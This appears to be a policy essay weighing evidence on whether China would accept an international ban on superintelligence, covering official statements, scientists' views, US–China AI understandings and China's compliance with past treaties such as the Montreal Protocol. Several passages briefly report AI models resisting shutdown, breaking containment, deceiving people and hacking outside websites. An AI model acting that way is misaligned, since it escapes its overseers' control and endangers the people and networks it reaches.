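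Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed that safety used to come near the bottom of Chinese leaders' remarks on AI and had now moved up. Lu thinks this is because Chinese models are approaching the frontier, and a country that wants to lead internationally has to engage with concerns that other countries share. Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic. Beijing has a reason to act if it talks about safety because its own models have become dangerous, but talk may be enough if it mainly wants foreign customers and influence.

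The Party's theory journal *Qiushi* went further in November. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some Chinese readers take the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely to mean a burst of progress, and that the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

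The statement was at least not a slip, because eleven days later Qiushi's website reran the whole passage on risks, including the sentence about human survival, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?").

Qing Yuan's remedies are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan asks governments to draw safety red lines, without saying where they should run, and to leave industry room to experiment. The essay's complaint is that export controls imposed by "individual countries" have damaged trust and made it harder to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. Because a full consensus is unlikely soon, Qing Yuan would start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. MIRI's staged route also begins by building confidence, but neither country could use a shared climate-warning system to learn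 what was happening in the other's data centres.

Not everyone in the Party press shares the alarm. In June 2026, *Qiushi*'s website carried an article from *Hongqi Wengao*, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, the more we need what?"), in which Yang Jianlei blamed panic about machines replacing humans on ignorance of the technology. Yang warned that such confusion could lead to strategic misjudgement, and described AI as a new tool of production with no independent consciousness. *Qiushi*'s own essay deserves more weight because the journal is more authoritative and the essay is newer. But if a campaigner quotes it as the Party's view, a critic may well quote Yang in reply.

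### Rules, and what they mean by safety

Rules for Chinese companies are usually better evidence than speeches, because the companies have to change what they do. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces the idea of loss of control through several official documents. A 2024 safety framework, which experts drew up under the guidance of China's internet regulator, raised the possibility of future AI obtaining resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added a principle of "preventing loss of control" and the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked that principle to human survival.

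These frameworks mostly give guidance. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued more practical guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers have to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its autonomous decisions. These guidelines are the most concrete Chinese measure discussed here. They give developers more work but do not stop them from training more capable agents.

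China will probably adopt more AI rules. On 3 November 2026, according to the news site ifeng, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China had already predicted in the DigiChina forum that Xi's speech would lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. She also expected China to keep supporting open source. The agency's promise will help campaigners more if the law restricts what companies may train, not only what they may release.

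Chinese statements about AI safety are hard to interpret because the word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials also use it for political security. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, examined official standards that test AI models for "core socialist values". The tests check whether a model recognises that advocacy of human rights can threaten state power, and that public artwork can be a form of extremism. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a set of Chinese AI safety commitments contributed to these standards. China Media Project concludes that the standards probably show what the companies mainly mean by safety in their pledge.

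This is a good reason to distrust the phrase "safe and controllable AI" on its own, but a weaker reason to dismiss a document that describes the danger in detail. TC260's remarks about models resisting shutdown and breaking containment are hard to read as disguised concern about dissidents. Campaigners would do better to quote these passages than another official's general support for safety.

Some officials do take AI risk seriously but think it comes from the United States. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. A minister with that fear might favour a treaty that restrained American companies, or might want a Chinese equivalent of Mythos as soon as possible. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026),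 the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. If she is right, rules against misuse would appeal to Beijing more than a ban on superintelligence.

### Scientists who support limits

The Global Call for AI Red Lines has prominent Chinese supporters, including Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the AI company Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of AI. Yao, Xue and Zeng also help lead China's AI safety institute, founded in 2025. That year, Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and asked for attention to existential risks.

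Xue and Zeng explained their views to an American audience in April 2026, when they joined a panel by video link at Senator Bernie Sanders's invitation. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* gives a transcript. Zeng said that he, Xue and Max Tegmark had all backed the Statement on Superintelligence. He argued that nobody yet has scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept from causing a catastrophe, or a practical method for doing so.

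MIRI quotes that argument but leaves out a later remark, "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI." Zeng hopes that a scientific breakthrough will produce a "super altruistic" AI that can live alongside people. He also doubts that anyone can make AI completely safe, because Gödel and Turing showed that some mathematical questions have no general method of proof. He wants scientists to make it as safe as they can before going further. His position fits the Future of Life Institute's demand for a prohibition that scientists could one day lift. It is much less clear whether he would support a halt lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues at MIRI think may be necessary.

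Xue was more guarded. He told Sanders that China tries to balance innovation and safety, and that its regulators work with companies and avoid heavy punishment unless the public interest is clearly in danger. He called international efforts fragmented, and blamed geopolitics, slow governance and uncertainty about the risks. He rejected the idea that the two countries are in a race, and proposed that their scientists develop safety standards and protocols together.

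Neither professor can commit China to anything, but their opinions are still worth knowing. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* borrows Sheehan's phrase "the world of ideas" for the scholars and other thinkers who help inspire and frame Chinese policy. Xue and Zeng belong to that world, having both served on a committee that wrote governance principles for AI in China. The later rules built on those principles.

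Such views also get some space in the Chinese press. In the newspaper dialogue *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), the commentator Peng Fei and Zeng discussed the international call to pause work on superintelligence. Zeng named failed alignment and loss of control as the core risks. Peng observed that people talk about AGI with enthusiasm but about superintelligence with apprehension. That distinction would help campaigners who want to ban superintelligence and leave most other AI alone.

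Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, has collected similar statements. In a 2024 interview it published, Zeng said that superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. The collection suggests that some of China's leading scientists sincerely fear superintelligence and have for years, but it does not establish how many officials agree with them.

### What Chinese companies say they want

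Chinese companies' plans are much less cautious. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, presented a roadmap to superintelligence at the company's annual conference in September 2025 and treated AGI as only a stage on the way. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

Zhipu is the company behind Z.ai, which signed the Global Call. Zhipu could pursue its self-training model and still respect the organisers' suggested ban on unauthorised self-improvement, as long as somebody at the company approved the work. Signing therefore restricts the company very little, and the wording would need to be much tighter to limit the activity that worries campaigners.

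Experts disagree about how common such ambitions are. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), a collection of expert interviews, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says he believes Chinese firms are more committed to AGI and self-improvement than most observers think, though he calls himself an outlier on this. He notes that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal. Thompson also mentions a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, which shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to that goal. This is evidence against Graylin's opinion that only one or two Chinese laboratories share Silicon Valley's faith in AGI.

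Chorzempa adds that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security. This attitude could make them careless without making them hostile to limits. If the Americans failed to solve these problems, Chinese laboratories would have no solutions to copy.

Believing in AGI is also different from expecting superintelligence soon. To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies seem to be starting to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots and experience of the physical world. They may expect this partly because China has plenty of robot makers and too few advanced chips. People who expect AGI to come slowly have less reason to want an emergency halt to training.

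None of these companies speaks for the government. Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI as a technology that can help a huge number of industries, and that China's political leaders have not concluded that AGI is close. The companies' plans matter to the China objection mainly because they indicate how much China would give up under a ban. Because Alibaba and Zhipu are trying to build such systems, Beijing would find a ban harder to accept, but its acceptance would be more convincing than if it had nothing to give up.

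### Six statements compared

The grades below are judgements, and "cost" means the cost to China's government of acting on the statement.

| Statement | Authority | Specificity | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi, July 2026: refine measures to forestall loss of control | Highest | Low: names no system or activity to forbid | Low until it becomes a rule |
| Ding, January 2025: help write "robust rules" through the UN | High | Low: leaves the rules to later talks | Low: China would help to write them |
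| Qing Yuan, November 2026: AI could threaten human survival | Fairly high: the Party's theory journal, but no named leader | High on the danger, low on the remedy | Low: asks for red lines without drawing any |
| Regulators, May 2026: agents' developers must be able to block improper behaviour | High | Moderate: describes duties but sets no limit on capability | Moderate: companies must do extra work |
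| Xue and Zeng: no superintelligence until it is safe | Low: influential advisers | Fairly high: names what to prohibit and when to lift the ban | High for Beijing, which has not made the promise |
| Zhipu: make the next model "fully self-training" | Low for the state, high for the company's plans | Moderate: a stated technical aim | Low: Beijing only has to permit it |

The first four entries are moderately good evidence that Chinese officials recognise loss of control as a problem, but much weaker evidence that Beijing would make large sacrifices to prevent it. Xue and Zeng endorse something close to what the campaigners want, though they lack the power to bring it about.

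Restricting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would be a stronger signal because China would be giving up more. These models have won Chinese companies users around the world, and Xi praised open source in Shanghai. Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing might restrict access to some of them, but cannot tell whether it would be acting out of fear of losing control or of leaking Chinese know-how. Even when China gives something up, campaigners would therefore need to know why before they could count it as support for a treaty.

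### Beijing has not called for a slowdown

No Chinese official has publicly called for slowing AI development, and the best-known official reaction to such a proposal was hostile. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay in favour of pacing the frontier, meaning deliberately slowing work on the most capable models. Within days China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script". Some American commentators concluded that China had rejected all cooperation on AI safety.

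*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) argues that this conclusion goes too far. Amodei had combined the proposal with demands for tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown on distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones. He also presented the Communist Party as the main reason America could not slow down for long. Sheehan and Zhuang observe that the Party will always respond to an attack on itself before considering the policy that accompanies it.

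Events earlier in the year fit their reading. In June and July, Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies all said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media covered these statements, but the government did not attack them. This suggests that Amodei's remarks about China provoked more of the anger than the idea of slowing down did, although the government's silence did not mean it agreed with the idea.

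Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than outright rejection outside government. Many Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan unworkable, as many Americans did. Some influential members of China's AI policy community privately expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing as one response. But Sheehan and Zhuang say that the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing". Their evidence is a much better reason to try negotiating than to predict that Beijing would sign.

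Beijing has not officially called for a slowdown, which should count slightly against the campaigners. Suppose a willing government had a 20% chance of having publicly called for one by now, and an unwilling government a 2% chance. The earlier reader, who gave a 30% chance that Beijing would accept a binding limit, should then lower that estimate to about 26%. The change is small because even a willing government has reasons to keep quiet while it is behind. It might fear that a slowdown would keep it in second place permanently, or prefer to wait for the Americans to ask so that it could demand something in return.

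The same silence is hard to explain if Chinese talk of safety is a trick to make America stop, as some critics suspect. A government playing that trick would have had good reason to encourage the head of a leading American company when he proposed slowing down, but China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering.

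## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI so far

Although no Chinese official has called for a slowdown, Beijing has reached several understandings on AI with Washington since 2023. These are usually better evidence than speeches because both governments must accept the terms. All of them are political commitments without legal force, and none gives either government inspection rights.

| Occasion | What the two governments agreed | How specific it is | What an outsider could check |
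|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | With 26 other countries and the EU, that the most capable AI could do catastrophic harm | Low | Whether they attend later meetings |
| Lima, November 2024 | That people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Fairly high | Almost nothing, since command systems are secret |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI | Low: no shared agenda | Whether talks take place |
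| Washington, September 2026 | To talk again by November and set up a channel for AI incidents | Moderate: a date and a purpose, but no threshold for an alert | Whether the talks happen and the channel opens |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | On American accounts, "minimum guardrails" and human involvement in major military decisions | Low: the wording varies | Almost nothing |

### Bletchley and Lima

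The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted. Its signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. The United States and China adopted the same text rather than issuing separate versions. MIRI reasonably cites the declaration among its promising signals from China, since Beijing joined its main rival in warning of catastrophe. But the signatories committed to little beyond research and further meetings, so a government that meant to race could have signed without changing its plans.

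The understanding that Presidents Biden and Xi reached in Lima is narrower and clearer. It followed formal talks on AI risk in May 2024, and both governments included it in their accounts of the Lima meeting. It comes close to the nuclear red line that the organisers of the Global Call suggest.

Even so, the two presidents' agreement would allow an AI system to interpret radar warnings, estimate the enemy's intentions and recommend a strike to an officer with a few minutes to decide. The officer would formally control the decision, but it might rest mostly on the machine's analysis. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, and that the two governments therefore need to agree on limits to its use. His proposals appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an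 issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China. Sun also wants to include Britain, France and Russia. Neither government has published anything as detailed as his proposals.

The AI talks that led to Lima then lapsed, and the two governments held no further formal discussion of AI risks for about two years. This happened even though US–China dialogue in general had recovered quickly. In spring 2023 there was practically no active channel below the most senior officials, but by the time of the Lima meeting Pacific Forum (2024) counted more than 20 dialogue frameworks. A halt as long as the one MIRI has in mind would have to last through many such interruptions.

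### A dialogue inside the trade talks

At their Beijing summit of 13–15 May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to revive the talks. *China-US launch AI dialogue* reports that China's foreign ministry announced a "constructive exchange" on AI and an agreement to set up the dialogue, but gave no details of what it would cover. US Treasury secretary Bessent counted talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements and said they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as criminal and terrorist groups.

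Bessent's aim is sensible, but it would restrain third parties and leave both governments free to build whatever they liked. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, hinted at something broader when he said before the summit that the two sides should "check brakes before setting off", but that remark did not set out an agenda. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, complained that China had not yet publicly stated clear objectives for the dialogue, which left the Americans to shape much of the agenda.

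AI was also a minor subject at the summit itself. The headline of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May is about deals for American workers, farmers and industry. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* ranks AI high among the important issues that received little attention, based on the official readouts and later interviews. There was talk of "standard guardrails", but The Next Web noted that the two governments had not agreed on record what those would be.

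Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks. China's commerce ministry did not announce a first session until 24 September, and it described the session as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including AI in the trade talks probably helped get it onto the agenda, because those talks already had both presidents' attention. But a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks, and trade negotiators may not be the best people to decide when a model is dangerous.

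Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also argues that somebody in each government has to evaluate models, define thresholds, settle disputes between economic and security officials, and authorise the next step. Without agencies that can do this, the presidents' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process".

### Two versions of the Washington agreement

Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced the closest match between American and Chinese texts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used almost the same sentences, with "AI" in place of "SI". The next exchange was promised "by November 2026" in the American text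 and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's name for all artificial intelligence. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term. But the State Council kept the ordinary word for AI, as did the state news agency, Xinhua, in *Urgent* (2026). This matters for campaigners because someone who reads only the American text could think the two presidents had agreed to discuss the technology that the Statement on Superintelligence would prohibit, when they had agreed to discuss AI in general.

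The incident channel is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed on. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, had warned in May that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. If an American model escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese network, a prompt call from Washington could stop Beijing from treating it as espionage. American companies had already disclosed cases of models hacking outside websites.

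But the governments have published very little about how the channel would work. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, proposes that civilian agencies run the channel, because military contacts are especially likely to break down in a political crisis. Under its proposals, attacks that one government attributes to the other would go through other channels, and the arrangement would include a formal provision for renewal.

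Even a well-designed channel would depend on each government choosing to report. That works for accidents, which both sides usually want to explain, but it would not expose a secret project, because a government hiding one would not report it.

The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments", according to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, called China's one-page statement "light on details". It also quoted a more hopeful Beijing analyst, Wang Zichen, who saw the new working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders.

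### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent told an audience in New York that the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This would be more useful than a general exchange of views, because if Chinese and American testers used similar methods, they could at least compare results. A week later the November round was still due, and neither the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mentioned it taking place.

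Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish these guardrails, and that Trump had discussed superintelligence with Xi without defining it. The term in May had been "standard guardrails", and no list of either kind had been made public.

Xinhua's official Chinese account, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), includes no guardrails. Xi asks the two countries to "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI's security risks and to ensure that AI always stays under human control. Trump lists super intelligence, after farm products and energy, as an area for cooperation. The account does not mention military AI.

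But the next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person being involved.

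These commitments are quite different. If a general ordered an attack using drones that choose their own targets, that would break the first version, because the drones would make military decisions alone. It would satisfy the third, because a person launched the operation. Whether it satisfied the second would depend on what counts as a major action. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

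Bessent may well have described the conversation correctly. Chinese diplomats already say in public that weapons must stay under human control, so Xi could easily have agreed. But an American official's television interview is weak evidence of what China has promised, and campaigners would be unwise to cite it as a red line Beijing has accepted. The Lima understanding covers less but is stronger evidence, because both governments published it.

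### What each side has refused

Only 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration on responsible use, and neither the United States nor China was among them. But China's delegate, Li Chijiang, told the meeting that China would not engage in an AI arms race and that relevant weapons must always remain under human control, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

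Geopolitechs also summarises how Jin Liang, a reporter for the newspaper *Beijing Daily*, explains the two refusals. Jin thinks Washington feared that rules would erode its technological lead and wanted to keep its options open on autonomous weapons, while China found the principles vague and worried that they would entrench Western dominance. The American motives sound more selfish than the Chinese ones, as one might expect from a Beijing newspaper, but Jin also gives China a selfish motive by conceding that it is catching up in military AI and wants room to develop its own systems.

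Jin adds that both governments doubted anyone could verify rules about secret weapons, and that each feared the other would cheat. This is the same objection that is raised about China, but it applies equally to the United States. It is a more respectable reason for refusing than hostility to limits, because better verification could in principle remove it. But the declaration was not binding, so a government that signed it would have risked little even if others cheated. Both governments therefore more likely refused because they wanted to keep their options open.

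Nine months later, on the day of the Shenzhen meeting (19 November), Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that rules could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported both positions.

Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. In May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, according to The Next Web, though none had yet shipped. In November, the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few because China was trying to build its own chips.

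Washington can tighten chip controls and still negotiate. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations favours combining narrow talks with pressure. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he predicted that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" at a coming Trump–Xi summit, and argued that only maximum pressure through export controls would change its calculations. If he is right, the November restrictions might make a serious agreement more likely later. The *Qiushi* essay took the opposite view of export controls, and a government that expects new restrictions whatever it does has less reason to make concessions.

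### Whether China is the unwilling party

The record gives little support to an objection that names only China. Beijing has joined the same understandings as Washington, and where both governments published texts, the wording closely matched. Neither joined the A Coruña declaration. In November 2026, it was the American president who spoke against international rules.

Critics can reply that Washington refuses because it does not trust China, so Chinese unreliability is still the underlying obstacle. Bessent gave this reason when he ruled out a pause. But Trump's own reasons do not fit this explanation very well, because they would remain even if China complied perfectly. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he objected that regulation would hamper innovation.

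Campaigners should also be careful about concluding that China is willing and America is the only problem. Xi could call for cooperation in Shenzhen while giving up almost nothing, since Trump had made it clear that nobody would ask China for major concessions. The understandings in the table also required little of Beijing. None required it to cancel a training run, admit an inspector or restrict a Chinese company, so the record gives no direct evidence of how China would respond to such a demand.

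It does give some indication of the terms China might want. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, one of the scholars in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, proposes that the two countries exchange incident reports and model evaluation methods. She says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Xiao calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers narrow agreements where interests overlap. Neither speaks for the government, but Beijing's conduct so far is consistent with both views. It has accepted reciprocal talks on loosely defined subjects, and it kept its own term for AI when the White House wanted a different one. A comprehensive treaty like the one MIRI proposes would be a much larger step, and whether small agreements can lead to large ones is a separate question.

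Evidence about China can at best persuade people whose real worry is China, so campaigners lobbying in Washington also need a case for limits that appeals to an administration with its own reasons to refuse them.

### Why governments will probably miss the end-2026 deadline

The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. As of early December, there is no such agreement, and none of the year's remaining meetings looks likely to produce one.

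The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6–7 July, co-chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, but it had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The General Assembly had set it up by resolution, following a promise in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, a UN agreement on technology policy. The Assembly limited the Dialogue to civilian AI, which excluded military uses such as nuclear launch. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* places the meeting among several that summer at which the two countries' approaches moved further apart. By late November the head of the UN was asking for safeguards within another year.

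That leaves the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year. They mostly have trade issues left to settle, including planned tariff cuts and the future of a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who says farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls and that both sides may want to begin with something easy. The leaders could still include a sentence about AI in a joint statement. But meeting the Call's demands would also require enforcement, which governments would need far longer than two weeks to design, even if the host had not just rejected global regulation.

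The missed deadline is poor evidence that China would never agree, though critics may cite it as further proof. Beijing never had a text to refuse. The closest the two powers have come to what the Call requests is still the nuclear understanding Biden and Xi reached in Lima, ten months before the campaign began.

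## China's record of keeping and breaking technical agreements

No AI understanding between Washington and Beijing has yet required China to give up much, so evidence of how it behaves under demanding rules has to come from other treaties. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as precedents, along with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out gases that destroy the ozone layer. It credits the protocol with averting an environmental catastrophe, but does not discuss China's conduct under any of these agreements.

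In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, says MIRI's draft took the idea of a neutral inspection agency from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the idea of declared, monitored facilities from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft also took challenge inspections, which let one party demand access to a site it suspects, from START, the American–Soviet treaty on nuclear arsenals. The Biological Weapons Convention has none of these provisions.

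### The Soviet programme that nobody could inspect

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and expanded its germ weapons programme soon afterwards. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people to work on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the convention gave them no right to visit. The full scale of the programme emerged only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

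Critics of AI treaties are right to raise the Soviet case. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons, cheated for almost two decades and faced hardly any consequences. Many of the Soviet scientists also believed that the Americans were cheating. Scher and colleagues expect each side to have the same suspicion about hidden chips.

The US State Department has concluded that China, which joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, kept an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s. Beijing denies ever having had one, and the convention still provides no way to settle the question.

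### How scientists traced a banned gas to eastern China

The most instructive Chinese case concerns CFC-11, a gas used to expand insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, which China joined in 1991, required countries to stop producing it by 2010. China has the world's largest market for such foam. One Chinese company told investigators that the legal alternative cost about 1,000 yuan ($150) more per tonne, Cooling Post reported, which created a small but steady incentive to cheat.

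After 2010, old foam should have leaked a little less CFC-11 each year. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), written for the treaty's scientific panel, describes how atmospheric scientists noticed that the amount in the air was falling more slowly than before. It had fallen by 0.8% a year between 2002 and 2012, but from 2014 it fell by only 0.5% a year. Global emissions in 2014–2016 averaged 67,000 tonnes a year, about 13,000 more than in 2002–2012. The difference in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, so most of the new gas had to be coming from the north. The rise in emissions began in 2013, and the first public report of it appeared in May 2018.

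To find the source of the CFC-11, researchers used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which lie downwind of China. When a plume of polluted air arrives, the CFC-11 reading jumps above its background level. Weather models trace where that air has been, and the researchers calculate which pattern of emissions would best explain all the jumps. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used four such models and found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

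This accounted for roughly half of the global rise. The method could not identify individual factories. Nobody has fully located the sources of the rest of the extra gas, because few parts of the world have stations close enough downwind.

The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence of CFC-11 use by 18 companies in ten provinces. The agency, a campaigning non-profit, had contacted 25 foam businesses through online trading sites, according to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). Of the 21 that replied, 18 admitted using the gas. Staff at a factory in Hebei said they received tips before central government inspections and hid their materials. Another company said contacts in the local environmental administration warned it of visits.

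### Denial and enforcement at the same time

The Chinese government disputed the findings. Hou (2019), in *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used*, reported in the state newspaper China Daily that a centre under the environment ministry had called large-scale use of CFC-11 "impossible" in May 2019. Hu Jianxin of Peking University gave Caixin the best argument for this view. Foam releases its gas slowly, so 7,000 tonnes of extra emissions implied tens of thousands of tonnes of illegal use, and Hu could not see who was buying it. Yao Bo of the China Meteorological Administration thought there were too few monitoring stations to support the estimate.

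Chinese officials had some reason to know better. In 2015, inspectors in Shandong found that one company had made 1,102 tonnes of CFC-11 in under a year. Chipperfield and colleagues later estimated, in the treaty's own report on the finding, that new production might have added as much as 112,000 tonnes to the gas stored in eastern China's foam and equipment. The quantities Hu had called implausible were therefore quite possible. Yao co-wrote the report and Hu was one of its advisers, although both had publicly doubted the finding.

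Officials acted on the problem even while denying its scale. UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) reproduces Beijing's account. Officials demolished an illegal plant behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning and two more in Henan. They inspected 1,172 businesses in 2018 and another 656 the following summer. To control carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, the ministry sent supervisors to all 16 companies that produce it as a by-product and ordered the companies to install meters that record their output.

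The penalties were light. Six companies caught using CFC-11 in the 2018 campaign were fined a total of 1.4 million yuan, or about 230,000 each. At a saving of 1,000 yuan a tonne, a company would have recovered that fine after 230 tonnes. The three demolished plants held about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11, less than 1% of one year's extra emissions, so either inspectors missed most of the industry or it had already shut down.

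Stephen Montzka, the American scientist who first reported the problem, told Inside Climate News, "We raised a red flag" (*A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*). Global emissions returned to their level before the rise, and Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that emissions from eastern China fell by about 10,000 tonnes a year between 2014–2017 and 2019. They expect the episode to delay the ozone layer's recovery by only 0.4 to 1.3 years globally, and by somewhat more over Antarctica.

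The usual account, that exposure led to a crackdown and the crackdown ended the cheating, is probably right in outline. But some illegal production of CFC-11 may have stopped before anyone outside China had complained. Factories that make CFC-11 often release two related gases, CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride, and emissions of both from eastern China began falling in about 2016 and 2017.

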